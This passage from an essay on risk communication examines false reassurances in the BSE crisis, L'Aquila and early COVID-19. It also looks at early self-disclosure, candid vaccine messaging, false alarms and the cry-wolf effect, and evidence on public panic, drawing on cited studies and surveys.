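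This complicates Lanard's rule that officials should pass on their own level of fear. In 1989 British officials were calm, and a minister who followed the rule would have sounded calm too. The rule would have helped from 1990, when the scientists became more worried but the public kept hearing the same assurances. Until then, officials would have done better to keep repeating the second half of Southwood's conclusion, that the consequences would be extremely serious if the committee was wrong.

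The effect on trust is harder to measure than accounts of the scandal suggest. Smith had by chance just surveyed meat consumers in central Scotland when the government made its announcement. *How now, mad‐cow?* reports that he questioned 50 of them again within three days and found that they trusted sources of information less. The timing was ideal, but 50 people in one region are too few for a precise estimate, and three days is too short to tell whether the loss of trust lasted.

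Almost three years later, most people in a MORI poll for the Cabinet Office still didn't trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, and they trusted scientists more than ministers. Yet people could evidently distrust the government and still be confident in their food. Farmers Weekly's *Government not trusted on food safety* (1999) reports that 86% were confident in the food they ate, although 54% were concerned about BSE and 57% about genetically modified food. There was a similar contrast in a pilot study summarised in Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks*. More than a third of respondents had stopped eating British beef, but only for a time, and the crisis had mainly affected their attitudes to food safety, regulation and official information.

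British trust in biotechnology risk managers fell in the late 1990s but recovered within three years. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* used British answers to the Eurobarometer, a regular European opinion survey, to test the common view that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. The share of people with confidence in those responsible for managing biotechnology fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002. Biotechnology is only a neighbouring field to BSE, as these figures concern crops instead of cattle, and industry and universities as well as government. They also start in the year of the BSE announcement, so they may miss an earlier fall.

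The people most affected may have reacted very differently from the public as a whole. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2001), an MP said that farmers and the families of CJD victims felt "bitterly betrayed". He complained that nobody in office at the time had apologised for the misinformation or explained it. The families had the strongest reason to be angry, but they were too few to show up much in a national poll.

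### L'Aquila, 2009

In early 2009, a series of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Physics World reports that the largest had magnitudes of about 2.5 until 30 March, when one reached 4.1. The head of Italy's civil protection department called a meeting of the national Major Risks Committee for the next day. Officials also had to deal with a local amateur who claimed to have evidence of a coming earthquake. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, geologists thought his method unsound, but his statements were alarming residents.

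The experts could have rejected the amateur's method and still warned people that the region was dangerous. Instead, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, reassured residents. In a television interview before the meeting, he said that the tremors posed no danger because they were releasing energy. This is wrong because the tremors released too little energy. Each whole step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so the magnitude 4.1 tremor released only about 1/2,000 of the energy of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake.

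An earthquake of that size struck early on 6 April. It killed 309 people and displaced 65,000, according to ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014). In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison.

AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) reports that the prosecution accused the experts of "disastrous reassurance" when they should have made clear that there was a real risk. Many people instead understood the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which no seismologist can do. Prosecutors argued that some residents, who would normally have spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, stayed inside because of what they had heard. If so, the reassurance did more damage than silence would have done, because it led those residents to abandon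 a sensible local habit.

At the appeal, the two sides disagreed about who was responsible for what the public heard, according to Mirtesen's *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, a repost of a news report. A defence lawyer said the minutes of the meeting contained the opposite of reassurance, and that speaking to the public was the job of De Bernardinis and two local politicians who were present. The prosecutor replied that the scientists were an official commission and not "four mates in a bar". He said one of them had asked the others about the idea that small tremors release dangerous energy, and none had answered.

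The appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but reduced his sentence to two years. A year later the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed both results. INGV, Italy's geophysics institute, notes in *Verdict of the Supreme Court* that the courts had found no crime in the case of the six. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) describes the remaining charge as concerning De Bernardinis's comments. The final judgments therefore held a public official responsible for what he had told people. They didn't hold the scientists responsible for his statements or punish anyone for failing to foresee the earthquake.

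The case also shows how an accurate statement can mislead. David Wolman, an American writer who investigated the first trial, wrote that a scientist who hears "improbable" remembers that rare events do occur, while other people take it to mean that nothing will happen. Residents could have heard the experts' own assessment and still gone to bed reassured. A calm but specific message might have helped, for example that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, and that people in old stone houses had good reason to sleep elsewhere if the tremors grew stronger.

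The trial is a poor measure of public opinion. The bereaved families stayed angry long enough to support years of litigation, but prosecutors and judges decided how the case would proceed. No before-and-after poll in L'Aquila separated anger about the reassurance from anger about collapsed buildings or slow reconstruction.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

Governments again reassured the public in early 2020, and Quartz collected three examples. Chinese health authorities called the spread of the coronavirus "preventable and controllable" a few days before they locked down Wuhan. The South Korean president said his country had brought the virus well under control, a week before health officials reported a surge of cases linked to a religious group. In late February, Donald Trump said it was very much under control in the United States, while the CDC was telling Americans to prepare for it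 to spread in their communities.

Lanard also criticised governments and WHO for a less obvious kind of reassurance, which was speaking for weeks as if they could contain the virus in China. WHO's director general still referred to a "window of opportunity" on 21 February. Lanard thought this took attention away from preparing for outbreaks elsewhere and may have encouraged travel bans and city lockdowns that were too strict. In 2009 she and Sandman had argued that people become more alarmed and less trusting when a government promises containment and then has to abandon it.

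Quartz gave the counterexample of Singapore, where a minister called community spread an "eventuality" on 7 February. Singapore also traced contacts closely and enforced quarantine so strictly that one man lost his permanent residency for leaving his home. Those measures, rather than its candour, could explain its low case numbers in February. Singapore looked less like a model after the virus spread through dormitories for migrant workers in April, so how successful a communication strategy seems can depend a good deal on when it is assessed.

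In South Korea, by contrast, the president's reassurance failed within days, but his government then expanded testing quickly, and in April his party won a large parliamentary majority. Voters had other reasons for their choice, so the election isn't a direct measure of trust in health advice. But the result fits a remark in the WHO guidelines that openness alone can't guarantee trust, because people also need to see that the authorities make competent decisions. People may forgive a false reassurance more easily if a good response follows it than if more false reassurances do.

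There is little survey evidence on the early reassurances. The German polls described in *An anchor in troubled times* found more trust in scientists in November 2020 than in September 2019, so the mistakes of the first months did not cause a general collapse in trust in Germany. But scientists had not given most of the reassurances, and a crisis can also make people rally behind experts. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* found lasting damage in a narrower group, the 265 vaccine-hesitant people who said official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines. About 61% of them felt that key information had been missing, including information about harms and uncertainties. Their complaint concerned the vaccine campaign, which came nearly a year after the first reassurances.

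### Disclosing one's own bad news

"Stealing thunder" means disclosing one's own bad news before somebody else does. The idea comes from trial lawyers, who often mention a client's criminal record themselves instead of leaving it for the prosecution to raise. Companies face the same choice when they find a defect that a journalist could also discover.

Researchers have proposed several reasons telling people early could work. People expect organisations to hide their failings, so an organisation that volunteers one looks honest. The news also loses some of its value to reporters, who prefer to publish what somebody tried to hide. And the organisation can explain what happened before a critic does.

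The honesty explanation has some experimental support. In *Softening the blow* (2014), consumers judged companies less harshly when the companies disclosed bad news themselves, because doing so made them seem more trustworthy. But when a company already had a good reputation, people reacted the same way whether the company or a third party disclosed the problem. A well-regarded health agency might therefore gain less trust by speaking first than the guidelines imply, though it would still give people more time to act.

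Trust in a person's honesty and trust in their competence also respond differently to an admission of error. In a series of experiments with doctors and politicians, among others, people found a confession more credible when the person explained why they were confessing or how they had noticed the mistake. The explanation made the person seem more trustworthy but no more expert. A ministry that admits it underestimated a disease may look honest, but it may have to repair its reputation for competence in other ways.

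The results are less clear when the discloser also caused the danger. Coming forward removes the suspicion of a cover-up, but it also confirms who was responsible. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* compared crises in which a product harmed people with those in which a company had behaved immorally. Disclosure by the company improved attitudes, trust and willingness to buy on average. It protected the company in the moral crises, but in the product crises it had no advantage over disclosure by a third party. Earlier studies had found benefits in product crises, so the question is still open. The kind of crisis also affected opinions of the brand by changing how much people blamed it.

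People may also recognise the tactic as an attempt to persuade them. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. In interviews for another study, some consumers regarded it as one more selfish strategy and distrusted corporations whatever they did. That study's experiment still found that early disclosure improved people's ethical judgement of a company, but the company had to follow it with action to gain credibility. *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (Zhou and Shin) compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere. Six pairs are too few to attribute the differences to culture, but they give reason to doubt that experiments with Western consumers apply in non-Western countries.

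Practitioners apparently know that disclosing bad news before others do ("stealing thunder") can help, yet they seldom do it. This may be cowardice, but it can also be a reasonable gamble. The experiments test who should reveal bad news, on the assumption that it will come out. A manager who thinks there is a good chance that nobody will find out faces a different choice, because staying silent may do the organization no harm.

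Stealing thunder differs from early warning in the same way, because a company discloses something that has already gone wrong, while a forecaster warns of something that may never happen. In 1990, British officials could have disclosed that the scientists had become more worried. That would have been close to stealing thunder, and it would have remained true even if BSE had turned out to be harmless to humans. Predicting an epidemic of CJD would have been much riskier.

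### Candid and vague messages about a vaccine

Officials who avoid candour often do so because they want people to cooperate. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether this helps officials in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021). Some researchers had called for "radical transparency", in which health authorities would disclose unfavourable information about the vaccines even if fewer people then wanted them. These researchers expected openness to at least support trust and limit conspiracy theories.

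Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes experiments with more than 13,000 participants, half Danes and half Americans. Petersen and colleagues randomly varied how a message described a COVID-19 vaccine. Some messages were open about its negative features, while others were vague and reassuring. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.

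| Message | Acceptance of the vaccine | Trust in health authorities | Conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid about negative features | Lower | Higher | Lower than with vague messages |
| Vague and reassuring | No higher | Lower | Higher |

The officials' fear was partly justified, since candour about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine. But vagueness did not make them more willing, and it reduced trust. The study included about 6,500 people in each country, so it was less likely to miss a real benefit of vagueness than a study of a few hundred people would be.

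Candour probably reduces acceptance more when the disclosed facts are worse. In a British experiment with 2,097 people, detailed information about COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, had no significant effect on people's belief in the vaccines' effectiveness, their concerns about side effects or their willingness to take them. The trial results were favourable, so an honest account contained little to put people off. When the facts are unfavourable, acceptance falls somewhat because people have learned something relevant. That isn't a failure of communication, though officials may regret it if they think the vaccine is still worth taking.

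The argument for candour is that it builds trust, and that this trust later makes people more willing to follow official advice. The experiment by Petersen and colleagues, which measured trust soon after people read the message, supports the first part. Stedtnitz and colleagues found that stating a range partly protected confidence in the vaccine when bad news followed, which gives some support to the second. Neither study followed people through a real campaign in which officials repeatedly asked for their cooperation.

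The trade-off could be easier for warnings than it was for vaccines. Candor about a flood usually gives people a reason to follow official advice, whereas candor about side effects gives them a reason not to. The exception is a warning that leads people to avoid something useful. If the British government had warned about beef in 1990, farmers would have lost sales, and the agriculture ministry had to take that into account because it was responsible for both farming and food safety.

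### Reassurances that proved right

The harm occurred in all three cases, BSE, L'Aquila and COVID-19, which is a separate matter from how officials communicated the risk. When an official correctly calls a risk small, no inquiry or trial follows, and usually no article, so a collection of famous reassurances will consist almost entirely of disastrous ones.

Suppose that small tremors worry people in 100 valleys, and officials tell all of them that there is little to fear. A large earthquake then follows in two of the valleys, so the reassurance fails 2% of the time. A historian who later studies well-documented cases will probably find the two valleys where people died, and could wrongly conclude that reassurance always fails. Whether the reassurances were wise depends on how bad the failures were as well as how rare, since two disasters may outweigh the benefit of reassuring people in the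 other 98 valleys.

For trust alone, the comparison is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability of the harm. If the harm comes, an official who warned people keeps more trust than one who reassured them, and *S* is the difference. If it does not come, *F* is the trust that an official loses through a false alarm, compared with one who gave a reassurance that held. On average, warning preserves more trust only if

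*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

At a probability of 10%, *S* has to be more than nine times as large as *F*. At 2%, as in the valleys, it has to be more than 49 times as large. Case histories of false reassurance suggest that *S* can be large, but they provide no information about *F*, so the advice to speak early can't rest on them alone.

In two of the episodes, in Peru and Missouri, the people who reassured the public were right. John Filson went to Lima in 1981 to tell people that Brady's prediction had no scientific basis, and seismologists did much the same about Browning's in 1990. We remember these reassurances only because the predictions were so famous, and dozens of similar ones about lesser-known cranks have presumably been forgotten.

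Officials also have more than trust to consider. If a warning would save hundreds of lives in the two valleys, they could reasonably accept some loss of trust in the other 98. If it meant evacuating whole towns for weeks, they could reasonably decide against warning people, especially since people can die in evacuations.

Officials can improve these odds by choosing what they say. "There will be an earthquake" would be false in 98 of the 100 valleys, and "there will be no earthquake" would be false in two. "A large earthquake is unlikely, but these tremors make it somewhat more likely than usual" would be true in all of them, and critics would have less to hold against the speaker whatever happened. Ehime Prefecture's notice of August 2024 came close to this wording. Such a message should reduce *F* if people remember the "unlikely", and it should preserve much of *S* if they hear the "more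 likely than usual" in time to act, which in L'Aquila meant before they went to bed.

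## What happens when the predicted harm does not come

Forecasters who warn of unlikely harms need to know how much trust they will lose after a false alarm. Studies of hurricanes and tornadoes have mixed results on whether false alarms make people less willing to act, but anger seems to be rare when the precaution was a small burden. Two influenza vaccination campaigns caused far more trouble for the officials behind them.

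### Why sound warnings often look wrong

Suppose protection costs *C* and avoids a loss of *L*. If the harm has probability *p*, people who do nothing lose *p* × *L* on average. Protection is therefore worth paying for when *p* × *L* > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Under the cost-loss rule, protection is worth buying when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it avoids. If protection costs $5 and avoids a loss of $100, the threshold is 5%, so a warning of a 10% chance justifies action. Over 100 such warnings, people who always buy protection pay $500, while people who never do lose $1,000 in the ten cases where the harm occurs. But in the other 90 cases, the people who paid for protection seem to have wasted their money.

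LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used the cost-loss rule in an experiment with psychology students. The students managed an imaginary road maintenance company and chose each night between spending $1,000 to salt the roads and risking a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Under the rule, they should salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid advised them, and LeClerc varied the minimum chance of frost at which it recommended salting. Frost came on 18 of the 60 nights. The table gives LeClerc's counts of false alarms, with the missed frosts and total costs calculated from them.

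| Aid advised salting from | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts missed | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

Nearly two in three warnings under the cheapest policy were false alarms. Stricter thresholds produced fewer false alarms, but more than half of their warnings were still false, and the frosts they missed made them more expensive.

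The rule is simpler than most real decisions. It assumes that protection always works; if protection prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would double. Evacuation also costs a family with a car and relatives inland less than it costs a nursing home, so the same advice may be right for one and wrong for the other. A road manager has 60 nights to see that a policy pays off on average, but influenza pandemics come only a few times a century, so the public judges a pandemic warning by a single outcome.

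### When preparation prevents the harm

Some warnings look wrong because people acted on them. Vaccination can stop an epidemic, and programmers can repair faulty software. When these efforts succeed, the public sees the same uneventful outcome as if the danger had never existed. Evacuating a town is different because it doesn't stop a volcano from erupting.

The year-2000 computer problem is a disputed example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting these faults, and in January 2000 only scattered, mostly minor failures occurred.

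Defenders of the effort say the repairs worked. Sceptics point out that countries that prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had little trouble. The defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers did find real faults that would have caused errors if left uncorrected, but this doesn't show that every repair was worth its price. A good test would have compared repaired systems with similar ones left unrepaired, but few companies would have agreed to that.

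Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by stating in advance what they expect to happen with and without preparation, and by recording the faults or infections that preparation stopped. A forecaster who predicts only the disaster will look wrong if people prevent it.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The "cry wolf" effect is a weaker response to warnings after false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book on the subject in 1984, studied it by threatening volunteers with an electric shock and then cancelling the threat. They tended to show less fear the next time. But fear in the laboratory is only a rough guide to whether people believe a warning. In another experiment, Hess and Breznitz measured 96 people's fear by their heart rate during a six-minute wait for a shock. Those who spent part of the wait on another stressful task, which ended 30 seconds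 before the shock was due, showed less fear than the others, although the shock was just as certain.

Later experiments measured decisions instead. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) had US students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Some students saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. In the version that most resembles a disaster warning, protection was expensive and usually not worth buying. In the rounds where it was worth buying, students bought it 88% of the time if they saw only the probability, 82% if they saw both, and 62% if they saw only the recommendation.

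False alarms partly explain the difference. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each wrong forecast lowered the odds that students would follow a later recommendation to depart from the usual choice. The odds fell by about 5% when students saw the probability and 9% when they saw only the recommendation. The count of wrong forecasts included both false alarms and losses that followed an all-clear, so these estimates don't isolate the effect of false alarms.

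LeClerc's road-salting experiment, later published in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), tested whether students would follow advice more often if it included the probability of frost, or if raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced false alarms. With the probability added, students followed the advice more often and made better decisions. It also seemed to raise their trust in the forecasts, from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though chance could explain that difference. Raising the threshold had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice, the quality of their decisions or their trust.

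Trust was somewhat higher across all the thresholds when there were fewer false alarms. But at the 40% threshold, students followed the advice less, possibly because the aid had missed so many frosts, even though they trusted the forecasts as much as ever. A forecaster who warns less often to protect their reputation may gain trust without getting more people to act.

The experiment suggests that probabilities help people who get many similar forecasts and see the result each time. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim in *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) that the public is more likely to trust and comply with warnings that state a probability. The participants were students with an average age of 19, deciding about imaginary roads, and the false-alarm rates varied only between 53% and 68%.

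### Hurricanes and tornadoes that missed

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the false alarm for Bertha may still have had some effect, but it clearly didn't stop people from leaving.

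When the interviewers asked about the next hurricane, about a third of residents said they would evacuate, 48% said it would depend, and 21% said they would stay. Only a few of those who would stay mentioned false alarms. Their most common reason was that they thought their home was safe. Of those who would stay, 81% had stayed for both Bertha and Fran.

Dow also concludes that government officials lost a good deal of credibility. The evidence for a loss is weak because the researchers had no comparable interviews from before Bertha, but officials' credibility was low. Only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Of those who said their next decision would depend on something, fewer than 2% named official orders. Residents wanted to know the storm's strength and track so they could judge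 for themselves.

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, which gives researchers many cases to study. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. After they adjusted for other differences between the tornadoes, a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This suggests that people in places with many false alarms are slower to take shelter, although these places may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

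US forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a tornado warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that this has led to fewer false alarms, but also more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons told the Monitor that reducing false alarms had merit. But he and Sutter had found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other.

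*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no sign that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought about 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms, while the true figure for their counties averaged nearly 90%. Their estimates were unrelated to the true local rates. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report taking protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report it.

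Lim and colleagues also found that relief and gratitude were much more common after a false alarm than during a tornado warning, and fear was much less common. Anger did not change significantly. About 58% of respondents said that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning, though 44% said it made them more critical.

Lim and colleagues cite other surveys with contrary results. In a study of 804 people by Trainor and others, those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they too had a poor idea of the local false alarm rate. Ripberger and others found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service.

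The studies may disagree partly because some surveyed people and others counted deaths. People can misremember what they did, or report what they think they should have done, whereas deaths are recorded. A small group that stops taking shelter could also raise the death toll considerably without changing a survey average much. False alarms therefore probably do reduce sheltering somewhat, even where most people feel relieved when the tornado doesn't come.

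People can stop responding to an alarm that repeatedly proves false. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, published in Nautilus, describes the town of Carnation, where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

### Swine influenza, 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza. Laboratory tests identified a swine virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed more than half a million Americans. Several other recruits had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested it had infected more than 200. The virus could evidently spread between people, but nobody had found it spreading outside the base.

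David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole population before the next winter. In his memorandum he wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza but gave no numerical probability. On 24 March President Gerald Ford, who was running for election that year, announced the plan on television after meeting scientists including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. Congress provided $135 million. Most other countries waited to see whether the virus spread, and Sabin later argued for stockpiling the vaccine instead of using it at once.

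Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, which delayed the programme until Congress moved the liability to the government in August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died shortly after their injections, and several states suspended the programme. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was to blame. When clinics vaccinate large numbers of elderly people, some will die soon afterwards from other causes, but officials hadn't prepared the public for this.

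The pandemic never came, but in November doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after about 45 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, had been vaccinated. Investigators later collected about 1,100 cases of the syndrome from that autumn and winter, and about half of the patients had recently received the vaccine. They estimated that it had caused nearly one additional case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all.

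The cost-loss rule alone doesn't show that the decision to vaccinate was wrong. Suppose the vaccine caused 30 deaths and would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic. Counting only lives, vaccination was justified if the chance of a pandemic was above 30/10,000, or 0.3%. But this compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing. Officials could also have stockpiled the vaccine until the virus appeared somewhere else. That would have avoided nearly all the harm in 1976, but influenza might have spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people.

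The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer from his post in early 1977. *The New York Times* had already published an article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco", and people who said the vaccine had injured them filed thousands of claims against the government. Califano also commissioned a review by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg of Harvard. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised experts for being too confident in theories based on little evidence, and officials for making a single decision to produce and use the vaccine without setting a date to reconsider.

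The consequences for officials, claimants and the press are well documented, but we can infer little from them about how much trust the wider public lost. The reaction to the pandemic not arriving is also hard to separate from the reaction to the injuries. If the vaccine had been harmless, the programme might have been remembered mainly as a waste of money.

### The pandemic of 2009

In April 2009, scientists identified another new influenza virus in Mexico and the United States. This one did spread around the world, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration meant that the virus was spreading widely, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, described its severity as moderate. Many people still took "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe, partly because governments had spent several years preparing for the much deadlier bird flu.

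In July 2009, British officials said that swine flu could kill as many as 65,000 people in the UK in a reasonable worst case. They lowered this figure to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, and the final count was 457. The first figure was an upper limit for planning, but they gave no probability with it, so it was easy to mistake for a forecast. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used fewer than 6 million.

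Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Researchers later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, which is comparable to seasonal influenza, though a much larger share of the dead were under 65. The pandemic was real but mild, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

In January 2010 the German politician Wolfgang Wodarg, who had called the 2009 swine flu outbreak a "fake pandemic", argued before the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that drug companies had influenced WHO. Critics noted that shortly before WHO declared the pandemic, it had removed a reference to enormous numbers of deaths from a description of pandemics on its website. That June, an investigation in the medical journal *BMJ* reported that manufacturers of pandemic drugs had paid some of the experts who helped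 write earlier WHO guidance on those drugs. WHO had also kept secret the names of the members of the committee that advised it on the declaration, saying this would protect them from outside pressure.

WHO asked an independent committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, to review its response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Fineberg had helped write the report on the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme. In 2011 the committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret, describing pandemics inconsistently and having no adequate measure of severity. It also concluded that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

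In French surveys, the share of adults with an unfavourable opinion of vaccination in general rose from under 10% in 2005 to nearly 40% in 2010, then fell to about a quarter by 2014. The 2009 swine flu vaccination campaign seems the most likely cause of the rise, but the surveys don't show whether people objected mainly to the false alarm, the amount of vaccine ordered, the alleged conflicts of interest or doubts about the vaccine's safety.

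### When the advice changes midway

The successive British estimates illustrate how forecasters who follow the evidence can look incompetent each time they correct themselves. Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, tested this with official advice on COVID-19. In their second study, 1,399 Americans read statements that emphasised either how the advice had changed or how it had stayed the same. One version said officials had first advised against masks and now recommended them. Another mentioned only that they had advised people to wear masks months earlier and still did.

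Half the participants first read a short message saying that scientific knowledge improves over time, so authorities who rely on the best evidence have to change their advice. The table shows average ratings of public health authorities on seven-point scales.

| | Advice described as consistent | Advice described as changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, without forewarning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, with forewarning | 5.01 | 5.09 |
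| Trustworthiness, without forewarning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, with forewarning | 4.98 | 5.08 |

When people had not been warned that the advice might change, reminders that it had changed lowered both ratings, and people were also slightly less willing to get vaccinated. These effects disappeared with forewarning, but forewarning also lowered perceived expertise among people who then read that the advice had stayed the same. Telling people to expect changes may therefore have a small downside if no changes come. This matters little in the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic, when officials will almost certainly have to revise some of their advice.

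Gretton and colleagues mention two limits that matter for false alarms. The advice in the experiment always moved towards greater caution, whereas a forecaster whose predicted harm fails to arrive has to move towards less. People may be more forgiving of someone who was too careful at first, but the experiment didn't test this. The forewarning also came from the researchers, and the same words from an official might sound like an excuse. It would probably help if officials said, when they issued a warning, which findings would lead them to lower it.

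### Which false alarms people forgive

The two-stage vaccine experiments suggested that giving a range can soften the reaction to later bad news, and the road-salting and token games suggest that stating a probability has a similar effect after false alarms. However, Bolton and Katok still found a cry-wolf effect among students who saw the probability. The probability also has to accompany the frightening number. "Up to 65,000 deaths" was quite precise about the harm but gave no probability, so people couldn't judge how surprising 457 deaths should be.

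The burden of protecting oneself seems to matter at least as much. In the token game, the cry-wolf effect was larger when protection cost 75 tokens than when it cost 25. Someone who spends ten minutes in a bathroom during a tornado warning loses little and may be grateful for the warning. Hilton Head, South Carolina, has only one road off the island, and the evacuation for Bertha caused a long traffic jam. Some residents later delayed leaving for that reason, and others mentioned the difficulty of getting home. In 1976 most vaccinated people gave up almost nothing, but a few hundred became seriously ill and had good reason to ask whether the warning had been justified.

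Explanations help in some cases. LeClerc cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms from a warning system better when they could recognise the cause. But when Bolton and Katok told students how they calculated their recommendations, the explanation did not make up for leaving out the probability. People may care more about why a particular harm didn't come, such as a hurricane turning north or a virus proving mild, than about the forecaster's general method. None of these experiments tested an explanation given after a failed warning of a catastrophe, when many people may already have decided that the forecaster was foolish or dishonest.

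The evidence on suspected motives comes mainly from history. Few people would think that the National Weather Service profits from tornado warnings, but Ford was seeking votes in 1976 and drug companies sold a lot of vaccine in 2009. A false alarm that benefits somebody can easily look like a deception, and a later inquiry may not change that impression, especially if the organisation kept relevant facts secret. WHO did not publish the names and declared interests of its advisers until August 2010, when it announced the end of the pandemic. If it had published them in June 2009, critics could still have objected to the advisers' links with industry, but they could not have accused WHO of hiding them.

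## When warnings lead to anger, panic or unrest

Warnings can lead to threats and violence against the people who give them. In the 1980s an estate agent told a geologist in California that somebody might put a bomb in his car, and in 2014 villagers in Guinea killed eight people who had come to teach them about Ebola. Anger is a more realistic danger than mass panic. Officials tend to worry more about panic, but disaster researchers have found very little evidence of it. Anger seems to depend less on how frightening a warning is than on what people lose and whom they can blame for the loss.

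### Why panic is rare

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) describes two main senses in which sociologists have used "panic": extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave small children behind. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the US, reports that most scholars think panic in either sense is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly. He told the sociologist Lee Clarke that he could cite only a very few marginal instances from nearly 700 field studies.

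*Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. Guests at first queued calmly for the exits. When smoke and flames entered the room, some screamed, pushed and jumped over tables, but they did not fight each other to get out. Clarke thinks more guests would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

These people were already in danger, while people who receive an early warning still have time to act. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, state that the public does not panic in response to disaster warnings. They think panic requires a closed space, an immediate and obvious threat of death, and an escape route that clearly can't get everyone out in time. A forecast that a volcano may erupt before 2035 meets none of these conditions.

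The two most famous supposed panics over alarming news were largely inventions of the press. In 1938 American radio broadcast a play about a Martian invasion in the style of a news programme. According to Quarantelli, only about 12% of the audience even partly believed it was news, and the stories of people fleeing came from sensational newspaper reports. In 1973 a Swedish station broadcast a fictional report of an accident at the Barsebäck nuclear plant, and other media soon reported widespread panic. A survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had even partly believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

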